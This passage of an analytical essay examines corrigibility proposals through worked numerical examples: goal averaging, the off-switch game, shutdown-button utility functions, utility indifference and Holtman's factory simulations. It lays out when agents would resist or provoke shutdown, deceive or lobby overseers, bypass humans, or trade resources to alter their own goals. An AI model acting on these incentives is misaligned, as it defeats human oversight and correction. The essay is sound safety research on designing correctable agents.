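One person's selves at different times raise the same problem. Peitler and Schlag consider someone who divides a fixed budget over several periods, and they treat each period's self as a separate person. Suppose there are two periods and spending c gives a utility of √c in the period when it happens. The first self cares equally about both periods and would split the budget evenly. The second self no longer cares about the past and wants the whole budget saved for her. If we scale both selves' utilities to the same range and add them, the best plan spends only about 15% of the budget in the first period. Peitler and Schlag note that this tilt towards later spending comes from assuming that people don't care about past consumption, and they leave open whether people do. The best plan also depends on the exchange rate between the two selves' utilities, and counting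 the first self's units for more would move it back towards an even split.

### An AI that averages its present and future goals

In a draft paper, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this kind of averaging to corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. He focuses on whether an AI will let people change its goals. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has a reason to resist, because it judges the change by its current goals.

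Goldstein's AI gets 1 util for each paperclip and has already made 500. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more. If it lets people switch its goal to staples, it will make 500 staples instead. Measured by its present goal, it gets 1,000 utils if it keeps that goal and 500 if it switches, so it keeps it.

Goldstein proposes that the AI follow a rule from Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* and maximise a weighted average of its present and future utility functions. With equal weights, keeping the paperclip function still scores 1,000, because the present and future functions are then the same. Goldstein gives the staple function 10 utils per staple, so switching to it scores 500 by the present function and 5,000 by the future one. The average is 2,750, so the AI accepts the change.

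Whether the AI switches depends on the number of utils assigned to each staple, here 10. With k utils per staple, switching scores 250 + 250k, which exceeds 1,000 only if k is above 3. At 1 util per staple, switching scores 500 and the AI refuses. Yet an AI that cares only about staples makes the same choices among gambles whether each staple is worth 1 util, 10 or 100. If the staple function also valued paperclips, its exchange rate between the two goods would be a fact about the AI's preferences, but it gives paperclips no value.

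The averaging rule needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Ann and Bob both existed whichever outcome came about, so a constant added to Bob's scale changed both totals equally. The staple function counts only if the AI switches, so a constant added to it changes only the score for switching. Adding 1,100 to the staple utility of every outcome, with staples still worth 1 util each, changes none of the staple preferences, but switching then scores 1,050 and becomes the higher-scoring option.

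Goldstein says that the AI will be corrigible if it trusts people to install the goal they promise and they can offer a "sweetened" goal, one that yields more utils for comparable work. He suggests starting an AI with a fairly dull utility function to leave room for sweeter ones, but that room runs out quickly. Suppose that after the switch to staples at 10 utils each, people want the AI to make pins instead. The AI has 500 staples and could make either 500 more staples or 500 pins. Keeping the staple goal would yield 10,000 utils, so each pin must be worth more than 30 utils. Every correction of this kind has to at least triple the utils per item, and the tenth would need more than 59,000.

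Goldstein also notes that the AI would want to change its own goal so that each paperclip counts for more. If it could get 10 utils per paperclip instead of 1, it would give up all 500 of its future paperclips for the change, because the 500 it already has would then score an average of 2,750 utils across the old and new goals. Both goals rank all gambles over paperclips the same way, so the AI would be giving up half its output just to change the unit in which it counts the rest.

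His first remedy is to give sweetened goals less weight. The table shows the weight on the staple function at which the AI is indifferent between keeping and switching.

| Utils per staple | Score of switching with equal weights | Weight on staples for indifference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | None is low or high enough |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2,750 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 25,250 | 0.01 |

These weights make the choice of unit harmless above 2 utils per staple, because the weight falls as the rate rises. In effect, the demand for indifference supplies the exchange rate. The price is that the AI no longer has a reason to accept the new goal, only no reason to resist it. (Goldstein takes the idea from work on shutdown buttons, where designers combine a normal utility function with one for shutdown.)

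Pettigrew suggests giving a future self less weight the further its utilities are from the present self's. This runs into the problem of units again. A distance based on preferences can't distinguish a "weak" staple function from a "strong" one, since they have the same preferences. A distance based on the raw numbers can, but it also treats the AI with 1 util per paperclip as different from the AI with 10.

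Goldstein's second remedy is to penalise effort. The AI uses the averaged score only for actions that take little computation, and judges laborious ones, such as a long campaign to manipulate its operators, by its present goal alone. People can then make a change of goal easy when they want it and hard when they don't. Computation has a physical unit, so the limit doesn't depend on any utility scale. But Goldstein acknowledges that the AI might still find easy, innocent-looking actions that slightly raise its chance of getting a goal that yields more utils, and that a chain of easy steps can add up to a laborious one. The limit also doesn't set the exchange rate between the goals' utilities, so at 2 utils per staple the AI would turn down even an effortless switch that people offered.

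A defender could fix the common unit by giving both selves' utilities the same range, which also fixes the zero. This would not reliably produce a corrigible AI, because whether the AI accepts correction would depend on how many paperclips its designers had imagined. If keeping the paperclip goal leads to the best outcome by that goal, it scores 1 for both selves, and no average can be higher. If the range extends to 2,000 paperclips, keeping the goal scores only 0.5, while switching scores 0.625 if 500 staples is the most the AI could ever make.

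The defender could instead use the values of the people who make the change. If a firm would trade one staple for four paperclips and sets zero at having made neither, switching scores 1,250 and wins. The rate then describes the firm's preferences, and the firm's own trades could prove it wrong. But an AI that knew the rate could maximise paperclips plus four times staples without averaging over selves. Goldstein prefers his approach to designs that teach an AI what people want because his should work with any initial goal. Using the firm's values gives up some of that advantage. The defender might reply that one exchange rate is much easier to specify than everything people care about.

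A third option is to treat the 10 as a setting in the software. The designers write the utility functions, so they can choose the number, just as Harsanyi's planner can choose weights. The averaged function then describes real dispositions of the AI. The designers could check this by offering staples at 2.9 and 3.1 utils. They would know from the rate of 10 how hard they were pushing the AI towards staples, but they would still have to decide whether that was the right amount.

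## The off-switch game, where being switched off scores zero

Goldstein's AI has goals of its own, so it will accept a correction only if people offer it enough utils. In an older approach, a robot's only goal is to maximise a human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

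The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means showing the human the plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows how good the plan is for her but can't write down her utility function, so the robot has only a probability distribution over the plan's possible values. Being off has a utility of 0, whoever presses the switch.

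Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, and switching off has 0. A rational human will allow the plan if it is worth +10 and switch the robot off if it is worth −8. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the highest of the three, so the robot should defer.

Deferring beats switching off by 6, which is the expected gain from good plans, and beats acting by 3.2, which is the expected loss from bad plans that the human would prevent. Neither figure can be negative, whatever the robot believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the plan could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot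 learns from the human's decision whether the plan is better than being off.

### What the zero does

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the utility of being off to 0 "without loss of generality". This is harmless because being off is one of the game's outcomes and serves as the baseline, so "+10" means ten units better than being off. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Change | Good plan | Bad plan | Off | Act | Defer | Defer − act |
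|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −8 | 0 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Add 5 to everything | 15 | −3 | 5 | 7.8 | 11 | 3.2 |
| Double everything | 20 | −16 | 0 | 5.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Add 5 to the plan only | 15 | −3 | 0 | 7.8 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Add 9 to the plan only | 19 | 1 | 0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0 |

The second and third rows describe the same preferences as the first. The last two don't, because they change the plan's scores relative to the score for being off. In the last row even the bad plan is better than being off, so the human would never press the switch and the robot gains nothing by asking. If asking lowered the expected score by 2, the robot would defer in the first row (4 against 2.8) but act in the fourth (7 against 7.8). A designer who adjusts the scores for the plan but forgets the score for being off can therefore change what the robot does.

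The ratio of 10 to 8 also needs to be justified. If the robot is unsure about the facts, such as whether the plan will work, both numbers are one person's utilities, and her choices can confirm the ratio. She should be indifferent between the robot being off and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of the good result and a 5/9 chance of the bad one.

But the robot may be unsure about her tastes, and then +10 and −8 come from two different utility functions that she might have. Comparing them raises the same problem as comparing Ann's units with Bob's. If we double the units of the function that gives −8, that score becomes −16 and the expected score for acting falls to −0.4, so the robot does better to switch itself off than to act. Deferring still scores 6 and is still best, because a rational human picks the option she prefers whichever function she has. The theorem about rational humans therefore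 holds without an exchange rate between her possible utility functions, but the figure of 3.2 depends on one.

### Paying to ask

If asking the human lowers utility, the robot should defer only if the loss is below 3.2, measured in the same unit as the plan. We can measure this loss from her choices too. If she finds an interruption as bad as a 5% chance of the bad result and a 95% chance of the robot being off, the loss is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4.

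*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports Freedman and Gleave's finding that the theorem's main results also require that asking for human feedback loses no utility. A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 has no reason to give up any utility to ask the human.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes a cost of communication in its version of the game. An earlier paper of theirs, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, notes that utility "lacks an absolute scale", so the cost must be set relative to the human's utilities. Both papers suggest setting it to a multiple of the absolute utility of the status quo, which is what the human gets if the robot does nothing.

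With that choice, the robot's decision doesn't depend on the unit, but it still depends on the zero. Suppose the multiple is 1. On the original scale the status quo has utility 0, so there is no penalty for asking and the robot defers. If we add 5 to every utility, the penalty becomes 5, which lowers the score for deferring from 11 to 6. Acting scores 7.8, so the robot acts, even though the human's preferences haven't changed. It would be safer to make the penalty a multiple of a difference in utility, such as the gap between the status quo and the bad result, because differences don't depend on the zero.

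### Humans who make mistakes

The argument for deferring holds only if the human's decision is related to the plan's value. If she pressed the switch half the time regardless of the plan's value, deferring would score 1.4, half as much as acting. If the switch works at random, deferring can never be better than both alternatives.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a robot that is certain of the plan's value should defer only to a human who always decides correctly. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

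For less extreme cases, they assume that the human makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She allows a plan worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she allows the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 31% of the time, and deferring scores about 3.4. The robot still defers. If β is 20, the figures are 62% and 40%, deferring scores about 2.5, and the robot acts. The switch happens at a β of about 14.8.

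β is in units of utility, so a designer who doubles every utility must also double β. Otherwise a human with a β of 20 would make as few mistakes as one with a β of 10 did before, and the robot would start deferring although nobody's preferences had changed. (If β stays fixed, the frequency of mistakes can itself define a unit of utility.)

When the robot's beliefs about the plan follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring has a simple formula:

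Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how fast the probability that she allows the plan rises with the plan's utility, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the plan's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Doubling every utility doubles both terms, so the sign of Δ stays the same. The mean μ has to be measured relative to the utility of being switched off.

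In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less valuable, and the loss was larger when the robot had more plans to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that normal distributions and this pattern of mistakes are often unrealistic. They add that the original analysis isn't fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and the human may be irrational. They replace the human with a rational player whose utility function is random. Sometimes it is the human's own function, and sometimes it is the negative of that function, in which case the player picks the worse option.

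In their version, the robot's choice depends on just five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. If she allows a good plan with probability r and fails to stop a bad one with probability m, deferring in our example scores

6r − 3.2m.

If the human errs 20% of the time in both cases, deferring scores 4.16, which is better than acting. If she errs 40% of the time, deferring scores 2.32, which is worse. The robot stops deferring when her error rate reaches about 35%. One probability in the printed theorem is wrong, but it is correct at the end of the proof.

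Stopping a good plan is the more serious mistake, because the robot loses a gain it would have made by acting. If the human fails to stop a bad plan, the result is no worse than if the robot had acted without asking. A careless human who never stops a good plan and stops only one bad plan in ten still makes deferring worth 3.12. An overcautious human who stops every bad plan and 60% of the good ones makes it worth only 2.4, so the robot acts without asking her.

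Wängberg and colleagues justify part of their simplification by saying that positive linear transformations of the payoffs never affect strategic play, so only the sign of the plan's utility matters. This is true of a rational human's decision, because she already knows whether the plan is better than being off. But the robot has to weigh possible gains against possible losses, so their list still includes the average size of each.

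### Learning what the human wants from her choices

Benavoli and colleagues object that the 2017 version unrealistically models an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, and that the robot never learns her preferences. The first objection seems weak to me. With only two options, a mistake is a choice of the worse one, and the negative utility function is a way to record how often that happens. The second objection is more serious, because the whole approach relies on human behaviour as evidence about what people want.

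They therefore recast the game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message before the other moves. The message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of actions. The robot uses it to estimate her utility function and to judge how uncertain that estimate is, then compares a new action with the status quo. In their example, an employee of an online shop would refund a customer immediately, and the robot might recommend asking for the product back first. If she switches the robot off, her utility is that of the immediate refund, which need not be 0.

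The main conclusions of the 2016 paper survive.

| Human | Robot | Deferring is |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Certain | as good as the best alternative |
| Always correct | Uncertain | always optimal |
| Sometimes wrong | Certain | never optimal |
| Sometimes wrong | Uncertain | optimal in some cases |

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. They conclude that designers should not use models that give point predictions with no measure of uncertainty.

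As they acknowledge, these pairwise choices can't fully identify the human's utilities, because any increasing transformation of them would give the same choices. The first three rows of the table need only the order of the utilities. The last row depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, which the robot has to infer partly from its initial assumptions about her utility function and the noise in her choices. Two robots that see the same choices could therefore disagree about whether to defer.

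The choices themselves can also mislead the robot. Suppose the human cares about two things and can't always compare them. Option X scores 9.47 on the first and 3.05 on the second, while option Y scores 9.10 and 8.88. If an interviewer forces her to choose, she may average the two scores with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. She picks X when the first score gets more than 94% of the weight and Y when it gets less, so she sometimes reverses her choice and looks irrational to the robot. A robot that is certain of her utilities will then bypass her. Benavoli and colleagues show that the results for rational humans return if she may answer that two options are incomparable. This means giving up the completeness axiom, and with it the single utility scale on which "+10" was defined. (The same paper proposes a separate solution for shutdown commands, which gives them priority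 over every other task.)

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, even if she sometimes decides badly. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The robot knows whether its code is the older or the newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and being switched off scores 0.

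| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always defers, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the robot instead runs the older code without asking and defers only about the newer code. The robot knows from its private information that the older code can do little harm.

Garber and colleagues prove that a robot can always defer to the human when she knows everything it knows. If she doesn't, they show that giving her more information can make the robot defer less often under the best policy. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such differences in belief undermine their own guarantees as well as the original ones.

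The robot may also have other ways to learn what the human wants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision is the only source of information, which they call an important limitation. If the robot could find out the plan's value on its own, it could disable the switch, investigate, and then act or switch itself off. In our example this would score 6, against 4.16 for deferring to someone who is wrong 20% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues, that a robot can serve an imperfect human better by working out her underlying preferences than by following her literal instructions. A robot gains less from leaving the decision to the human as it gets better at predicting what she would want.

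## The shutdown button and the score given to shutdown

The robot in the off-switch game leaves its off switch enabled because it can learn something from the human's decision. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already doubted that an agent's uncertainty about its goal would make it easy to correct. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent will try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

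Soares and colleagues therefore gave their agent a fixed goal and looked for a utility function that would make it accept shutdown anyway. The agent should shut down if someone presses its shutdown button, and it should neither prevent a press nor cause one. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. They chose this problem because it is a small, exact case of corrigibility, and they did not expect anyone to attach literal shutdown buttons to real systems.

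In the model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. If they haven't, it follows the normal utility function, U_N, which is the programmers' first attempt to describe what they want and may contain mistakes. If they have, it follows the shutdown utility function, U_S. In the simplest version, U_S gives a score of c for shutting down and some lower score for anything else.

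### Why c matters only when the functions are joined

Soares and colleagues claim that the value of c does not affect the preferences in U_S, but that it matters once U_S and U_N form a single function. These claims seem to conflict.

On its own, U_S ranks only what the agent can do after the button is pressed. Scoring shutting down at 1 and carrying on at 0 gives the same ranking as scoring them at 1,000 and −5, because a positive affine transformation turns one pair of scores into the other, so the agent shuts down in both cases.

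Before it knows whether there will be a press, the agent has to choose between gambles. Its score for a first action is

(chance of no press) × (U_N of carrying on) + (chance of a press) × c.

The lower score in U_S no longer matters, because the agent always shuts down after a press. But c is now on the same scale as the values of U_N, and a permitted rescaling must apply to every value on that scale. Changing c alone makes shutdown better or worse relative to everything else. A designer who picks c is therefore choosing how to convert units of one utility function into units of the other and where to set their common zero, and neither function contains the information needed to make these choices.

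Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 by U_N if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone does. The agent could instead resist, for example by deceiving the programmers. This cuts the chance of a press to 10%, but it takes effort, so the outcome without a press is worth only 9. Or the agent could provoke a press, which raises the chance to 90% and also lowers the value of the outcome without a press to 9. The table gives the expected utility of each action for several values of c.

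| c | Default | Resist | Provoke | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Resist |
| 7.75 | 8.875 | 8.875 | 7.875 | Default or resist |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | Default |
| 10.25 | 10.125 | 9.125 | 10.125 | Default or provoke |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | Provoke |

The agent resists shutdown if c is below 7.75 and causes the button to be pressed if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these always exist.

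### The two theorems

Let v be the value of the default action if there is no press, and p the chance of no press. Resisting costs k, so carrying on is worth v − k, and it reduces the chance of a press by δ. The expected utilities are

default: p·v + (1 − p)·c

resist: (p + δ)·(v − k) + (1 − p − δ)·c.

Subtracting the first from the second gives

δ·(v − c) − (p + δ)·k.

The agent resists when this is positive, which means when

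(v − c) / k > 1 + p/δ.

However large k is, a low enough c will satisfy this inequality. This is Theorem 1: if an action makes a button press less likely but reduces U_N, the agent will still take it whenever c is below a certain value.

For Theorem 2, suppose that provoking a press also costs k and raises the chance of a press by δ. The same algebra with the sign of δ reversed shows that the agent provokes a press when

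(c − v) / k > p/δ − 1,

which is true whenever c is high enough. This failure could be very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make the programmers press it.

In the example, p is 0.5 and δ is 0.4, so the bounds are 2.25 for resisting and 0.25 for provoking. They differ because the agent incurs the loss from interfering only if nobody presses the button. The chance of that is 90% after resisting and 10% after provoking, so provoking carries a smaller expected loss.

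(Not every action that fits the description in Theorem 1 is manipulative. An agent that takes extra trouble to make a new machine obey shutdown commands may reassure the programmers, and so make a press less likely.)

The left-hand side of each inequality is a ratio of differences, so the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the zero or unit of the joined scale. The next table starts from c = 9 and shows what happens when a designer rescales both functions together or only one of them.

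| Change | Default, no press | Resist, no press | c | (v − c) / k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | Default |
| Multiply both functions by 10 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 1 | Default |
| Multiply U_N alone by 10 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 9.1 | Resist |
| Add 2 to U_N alone | 12 | 11 | 9 | 3 | Resist |
| Add 2 to U_S alone | 10 | 9 | 11 | −1 | Provoke |

The last three changes leave the preferences within each function unchanged, yet each turns a compliant agent into one that interferes with its button. We therefore can't judge whether an agent is safe from the fact that shutdown is worth 9. At least for this way of resisting, the agent is safe if the step in utility from shutdown up to the default is no more than 2.25 times the utility it loses by resisting.

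We can test that second claim by offering the agent a choice between the outcome worth 9 for certain and a gamble with a 5/9 chance of the outcome worth 10 and shutdown otherwise. If it prefers the certain outcome, the ratio is above 2.25 and the agent will resist, but it won't resist if it prefers the gamble.

The safe range for c shrinks as the penalty for interference gets smaller. If the penalties for resisting and provoking are 0.01 instead of 1, c has to lie between 9.9775 and 10.0025. Soares and colleagues point out that c must get closer to the best score available without a press, here 10, as the penalty for manipulation falls. When c is exactly 10, the default scores 10 whether or not there is a press, and nothing else can score more.

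Programmers could hardly keep c at that value, because they would have to know the agent's prospects when they built it, and those prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 50, it has a strong reason to avoid a shutdown worth 10, and if its prospects later fall below 10, it has a reason to seek one.

### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues therefore examine a way to make the agent correct the score itself, adapted from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors. If there is no press, the agent still follows U_N. After a press, it follows U_S + f(a), where a is the first action it took and

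f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected if the button had not been pressed, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S.

After a press, f(a) is a constant, because the first action lies in the past. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options by U_S and shuts down. Before that, its expected score after a press equals its expected score without one, so the chance of a press no longer matters:

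E[U | a] = E[U_N | no press, a].

For any value of c, the default in the example now scores 10, and resisting and provoking each score 9. The agent will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a button press.

This also removes the exchange-rate problem. U_S does not appear in the last formula, so replacing it with any positive affine transformation of itself leaves the agent's first action unchanged. The second action also stays the same, because the transformation preserves the ranking within U_S. Rescaling U_N changes the scores of all first actions in the same way, so their order stays the same. Designers can therefore write the two functions on unrelated scales, and the correction will adjust for the difference.

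### What indifference costs

An agent that ignores the scale of U_S when choosing its first action also ignores how that action affects U_S. Suppose the agent is about to write software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machines stop safely after someone presses the button would take a little extra work, which would lower U_N by 0.01. Leaving that feature out would lower U_S by 1,000 if someone pressed the button.

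| Software | U_N, no press | U_S, press | Correction | Corrected score, press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop safely | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines keep running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction cancels the whole loss of 1,000, so the agent leaves the feature out. It would do the same if the loss were a billion. In general, by Theorem 6, the agent takes the action that is better by U_N, however small the advantage and however much worse the action is by U_S. It will not give up any U_N to ensure that the systems it builds obey shutdown commands, or to keep its own ability to shut down when it rewrites its code.

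Soares and colleagues ask how much such an agent *should* give up to ensure that it can shut down. "Any amount" is a poor answer, because the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Any other answer requires an exchange rate between U_N and U_S, which indifference was supposed to make unnecessary.

The second problem arises when the agent can learn other things while learning about the button. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could first build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent then gets a corrected score of 10 for being shut down, so it builds the arm.

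Part of the trouble is that the compensation after a press doesn't change when news about the coin arrives. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation of the paper, compares this to a casino game. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and a red box holds $50. You get the red box if anyone presses a button, and the blue box otherwise. You have no reason to interfere until you see the coin. Then you want someone to press the button if the coin shows tails, and you want to prevent a press if it shows heads.

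A fixed compensation of 5 would also raise the value of building the arm, but only to 7.5. The value rises the rest of the way to 10 because the agent calculates the compensation as if the button had not been pressed, which, with the arm in place, means assuming heads.

Rescaling U_N or U_S doesn't fix this failure either, because the agent still prefers building the arm to watching. A larger version of this failure could be disastrous, because an agent that can't build an arm may commit itself to destructive acts after bad luck so that the programmers will press the button. Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but that Theorem 6 would be harder to get around.

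### Calculating the compensation later

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested corrections of this kind by simulating an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Petrol cars earn the agent 2 units each until people press a "stop petrol cars" button, and −2 each after that. Electric cars earn 1 each throughout. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without lobbying, people press it at the end of the sixth step.

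Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent lobbied for delay at 1.5 or less and for an earlier press at 2.5 or more, and it didn't lobby at 2. These are the failures in Theorems 1 and 2, and the balance falls at 2 only because a petrol car earns 2 before the press. Values very close to 2 should also work, although Holtman calls 2 the value at which lobbying is "exactly suppressed". At 1.99, delaying the press by one step gains 0.1 units, while each act of lobbying means making one fewer petrol car, which is worth 2. The simulation used values half a unit apart, which is too coarse to show this.

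Holtman also suggests reading the rewards as profit margins. Money then supplies the exchange rate, and the agent lobbies because the new rule really would reduce the firm's profits.

In Holtman's main design, the agent calculates its compensation when the button is pressed, as the value it would then expect from carrying on as normal minus the value it expects from its new rewards. The new rewards cancel out, as U_S does under utility indifference, so their scale makes no difference. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power in the comparison.

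Another simulation shows that the sizes matter little. Holtman gave the agent actions that pressed or disabled the button and, as a side effect, changed that step's car output. If the action cut output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If it raised output by 1%, the agent interfered, and if output stayed the same, the agent was indifferent. Holtman therefore recommends building the button so that tampering with it always uses resources.

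The later calculation also removes the reward for bad luck in the coin problem. Holtman gave the agent a gamble that produced 20 cars if it won, or none and a button press if it lost. With a correction modelled on the 2015 one, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was only 30%. With the new correction, it did not gamble when the chance was below 50%, because the gamble would then produce fewer than the usual ten cars on average. Above 50% it did gamble, and the risk of a button press did not affect its choice. Holtman counts this as a breach of the rule against causing presses.

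Relative scale matters again as soon as the agent has to prepare for what happens after the button is pressed. In one simulation, the agent had to give up one petrol car to keep its ability to build electric cars. With the correction alone, it kept the petrol car and lost the ability. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 units for any state in which the expected value of the agent's rewards after a press would fall below 5, and the agent then gave up the car. But if someone multiplied the rewards for cars before the press by a million and left the penalty at 10,000, the agent would go back to keeping the petrol car.

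A different penalty of 10,000 shows more directly what such a number means. Holtman imagined a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes its own correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars but accepted 5,006. It now required 5,000 more cars because each car is worth 2. Holtman warns that a huge penalty might lead the agent to divert resources to protect its reward function from giant meteorites, or to give in to threats that are hardly credible.

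Holtman also tried using only 90% of the correction. After a press, the agent expects 90% of the value of carrying on plus 10% of the value of its new rewards, so it gives a little weight to what happens after the press. The agent avoided building a second assembly line that nobody could stop, but it also started to lobby again.

Even the full correction depends on scale unless the agent's two estimates of its new rewards cancel. Holtman found that an agent could build a device that would sabotage electric car production if it detected an agent running purely on the new rewards. The device would operate only in the imagined future used to calculate the correction, so the agent would subtract too little and keep the difference. That gain depends on the scale of the new rewards. Holtman's improved version prevents this by giving the imagined shutdown agent the same stored reward function as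 the real one, so that no device could tell them apart.

These corrected agents all plan as if nobody will ever press the button. In one run, the agent stopped production to build a faster petrol line just before the button was pressed, and it never used the line.

### Indifference and sane bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, shows that some waste of this kind is unavoidable. It considers an agent with a utility function U and an event, such as a shutdown, that we want the agent to be indifferent to. It states two conditions that the agent should apparently meet.

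- *Weak indifference.* If action A has higher expected utility than B given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers A to B.
- *Sane pure bets.* If A and B make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and we want the agent to be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a pacifist, and he is so persuasive that the country he visits will probably surrender. He charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits.

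| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sane betting makes the second row better than the first, because the chances are the same and the expected utility is higher. Weak indifference makes the third row better than the second, because it pays 0.1 more whoever wins. Sane betting then makes the fourth row better than the third, and weak indifference makes the first row better than the fourth. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with transitive preferences can meet both conditions. According to the post, a similar example exists for any utility function that gives different values to at least two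 outcomes.

The proof uses only one utility function, and rescaling that function changes nothing, so the proof doesn't depend on an exchange rate. Weak indifference compares outcomes only within each case, so it would still hold if the utilities were rescaled separately for worlds where the event happens and worlds where it doesn't. Betting sanely, however, requires a single scale for both cases, because it involves weighing a gain in one against a loss in the other. This explains why utility indifference, which also holds under separate rescaling, leads to bad bets. The post describes an agent that wants paperclips and can bet on its own shutdown without affecting whether it happens. The agent would accept a bet that wins one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if someone does, even if a press is almost certain.

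The rule about sane bets may not be desirable, though. A commenter on the post imagines an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence. It could do careful studies or release a virus that makes people cleverer and makes them love the AI. Both plans might carry almost no chance that the shutdown button is pressed, and the virus would work sooner, so the rule favours the virus, even though an agent that people can correct should not choose it.

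The same commenter sketches an alternative in which the agent adds two scores for each action, each with a fixed weight. One is the U_N it would expect if something outside its control prevented a press, and the other is the U_S it would expect if something outside its control ensured one. The agent then gains nothing by changing the actual chance of a press, but it will accept some loss to get machinery that stops safely. In the construction example, it would accept the loss of 0.01 if the weight on U_S were more than a hundred-thousandth of the weight on U_N. This proposal needs an exchange rate between the two functions, because changing the unit of one can change which action scores highest. It needs no common zero, because both scores count for every action, so adding a constant to either function raises every total equally. The commenter admits that no utility function seems to represent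 such an agent, and that it must therefore be irrational in some way.

### Rewarding the willingness to accept

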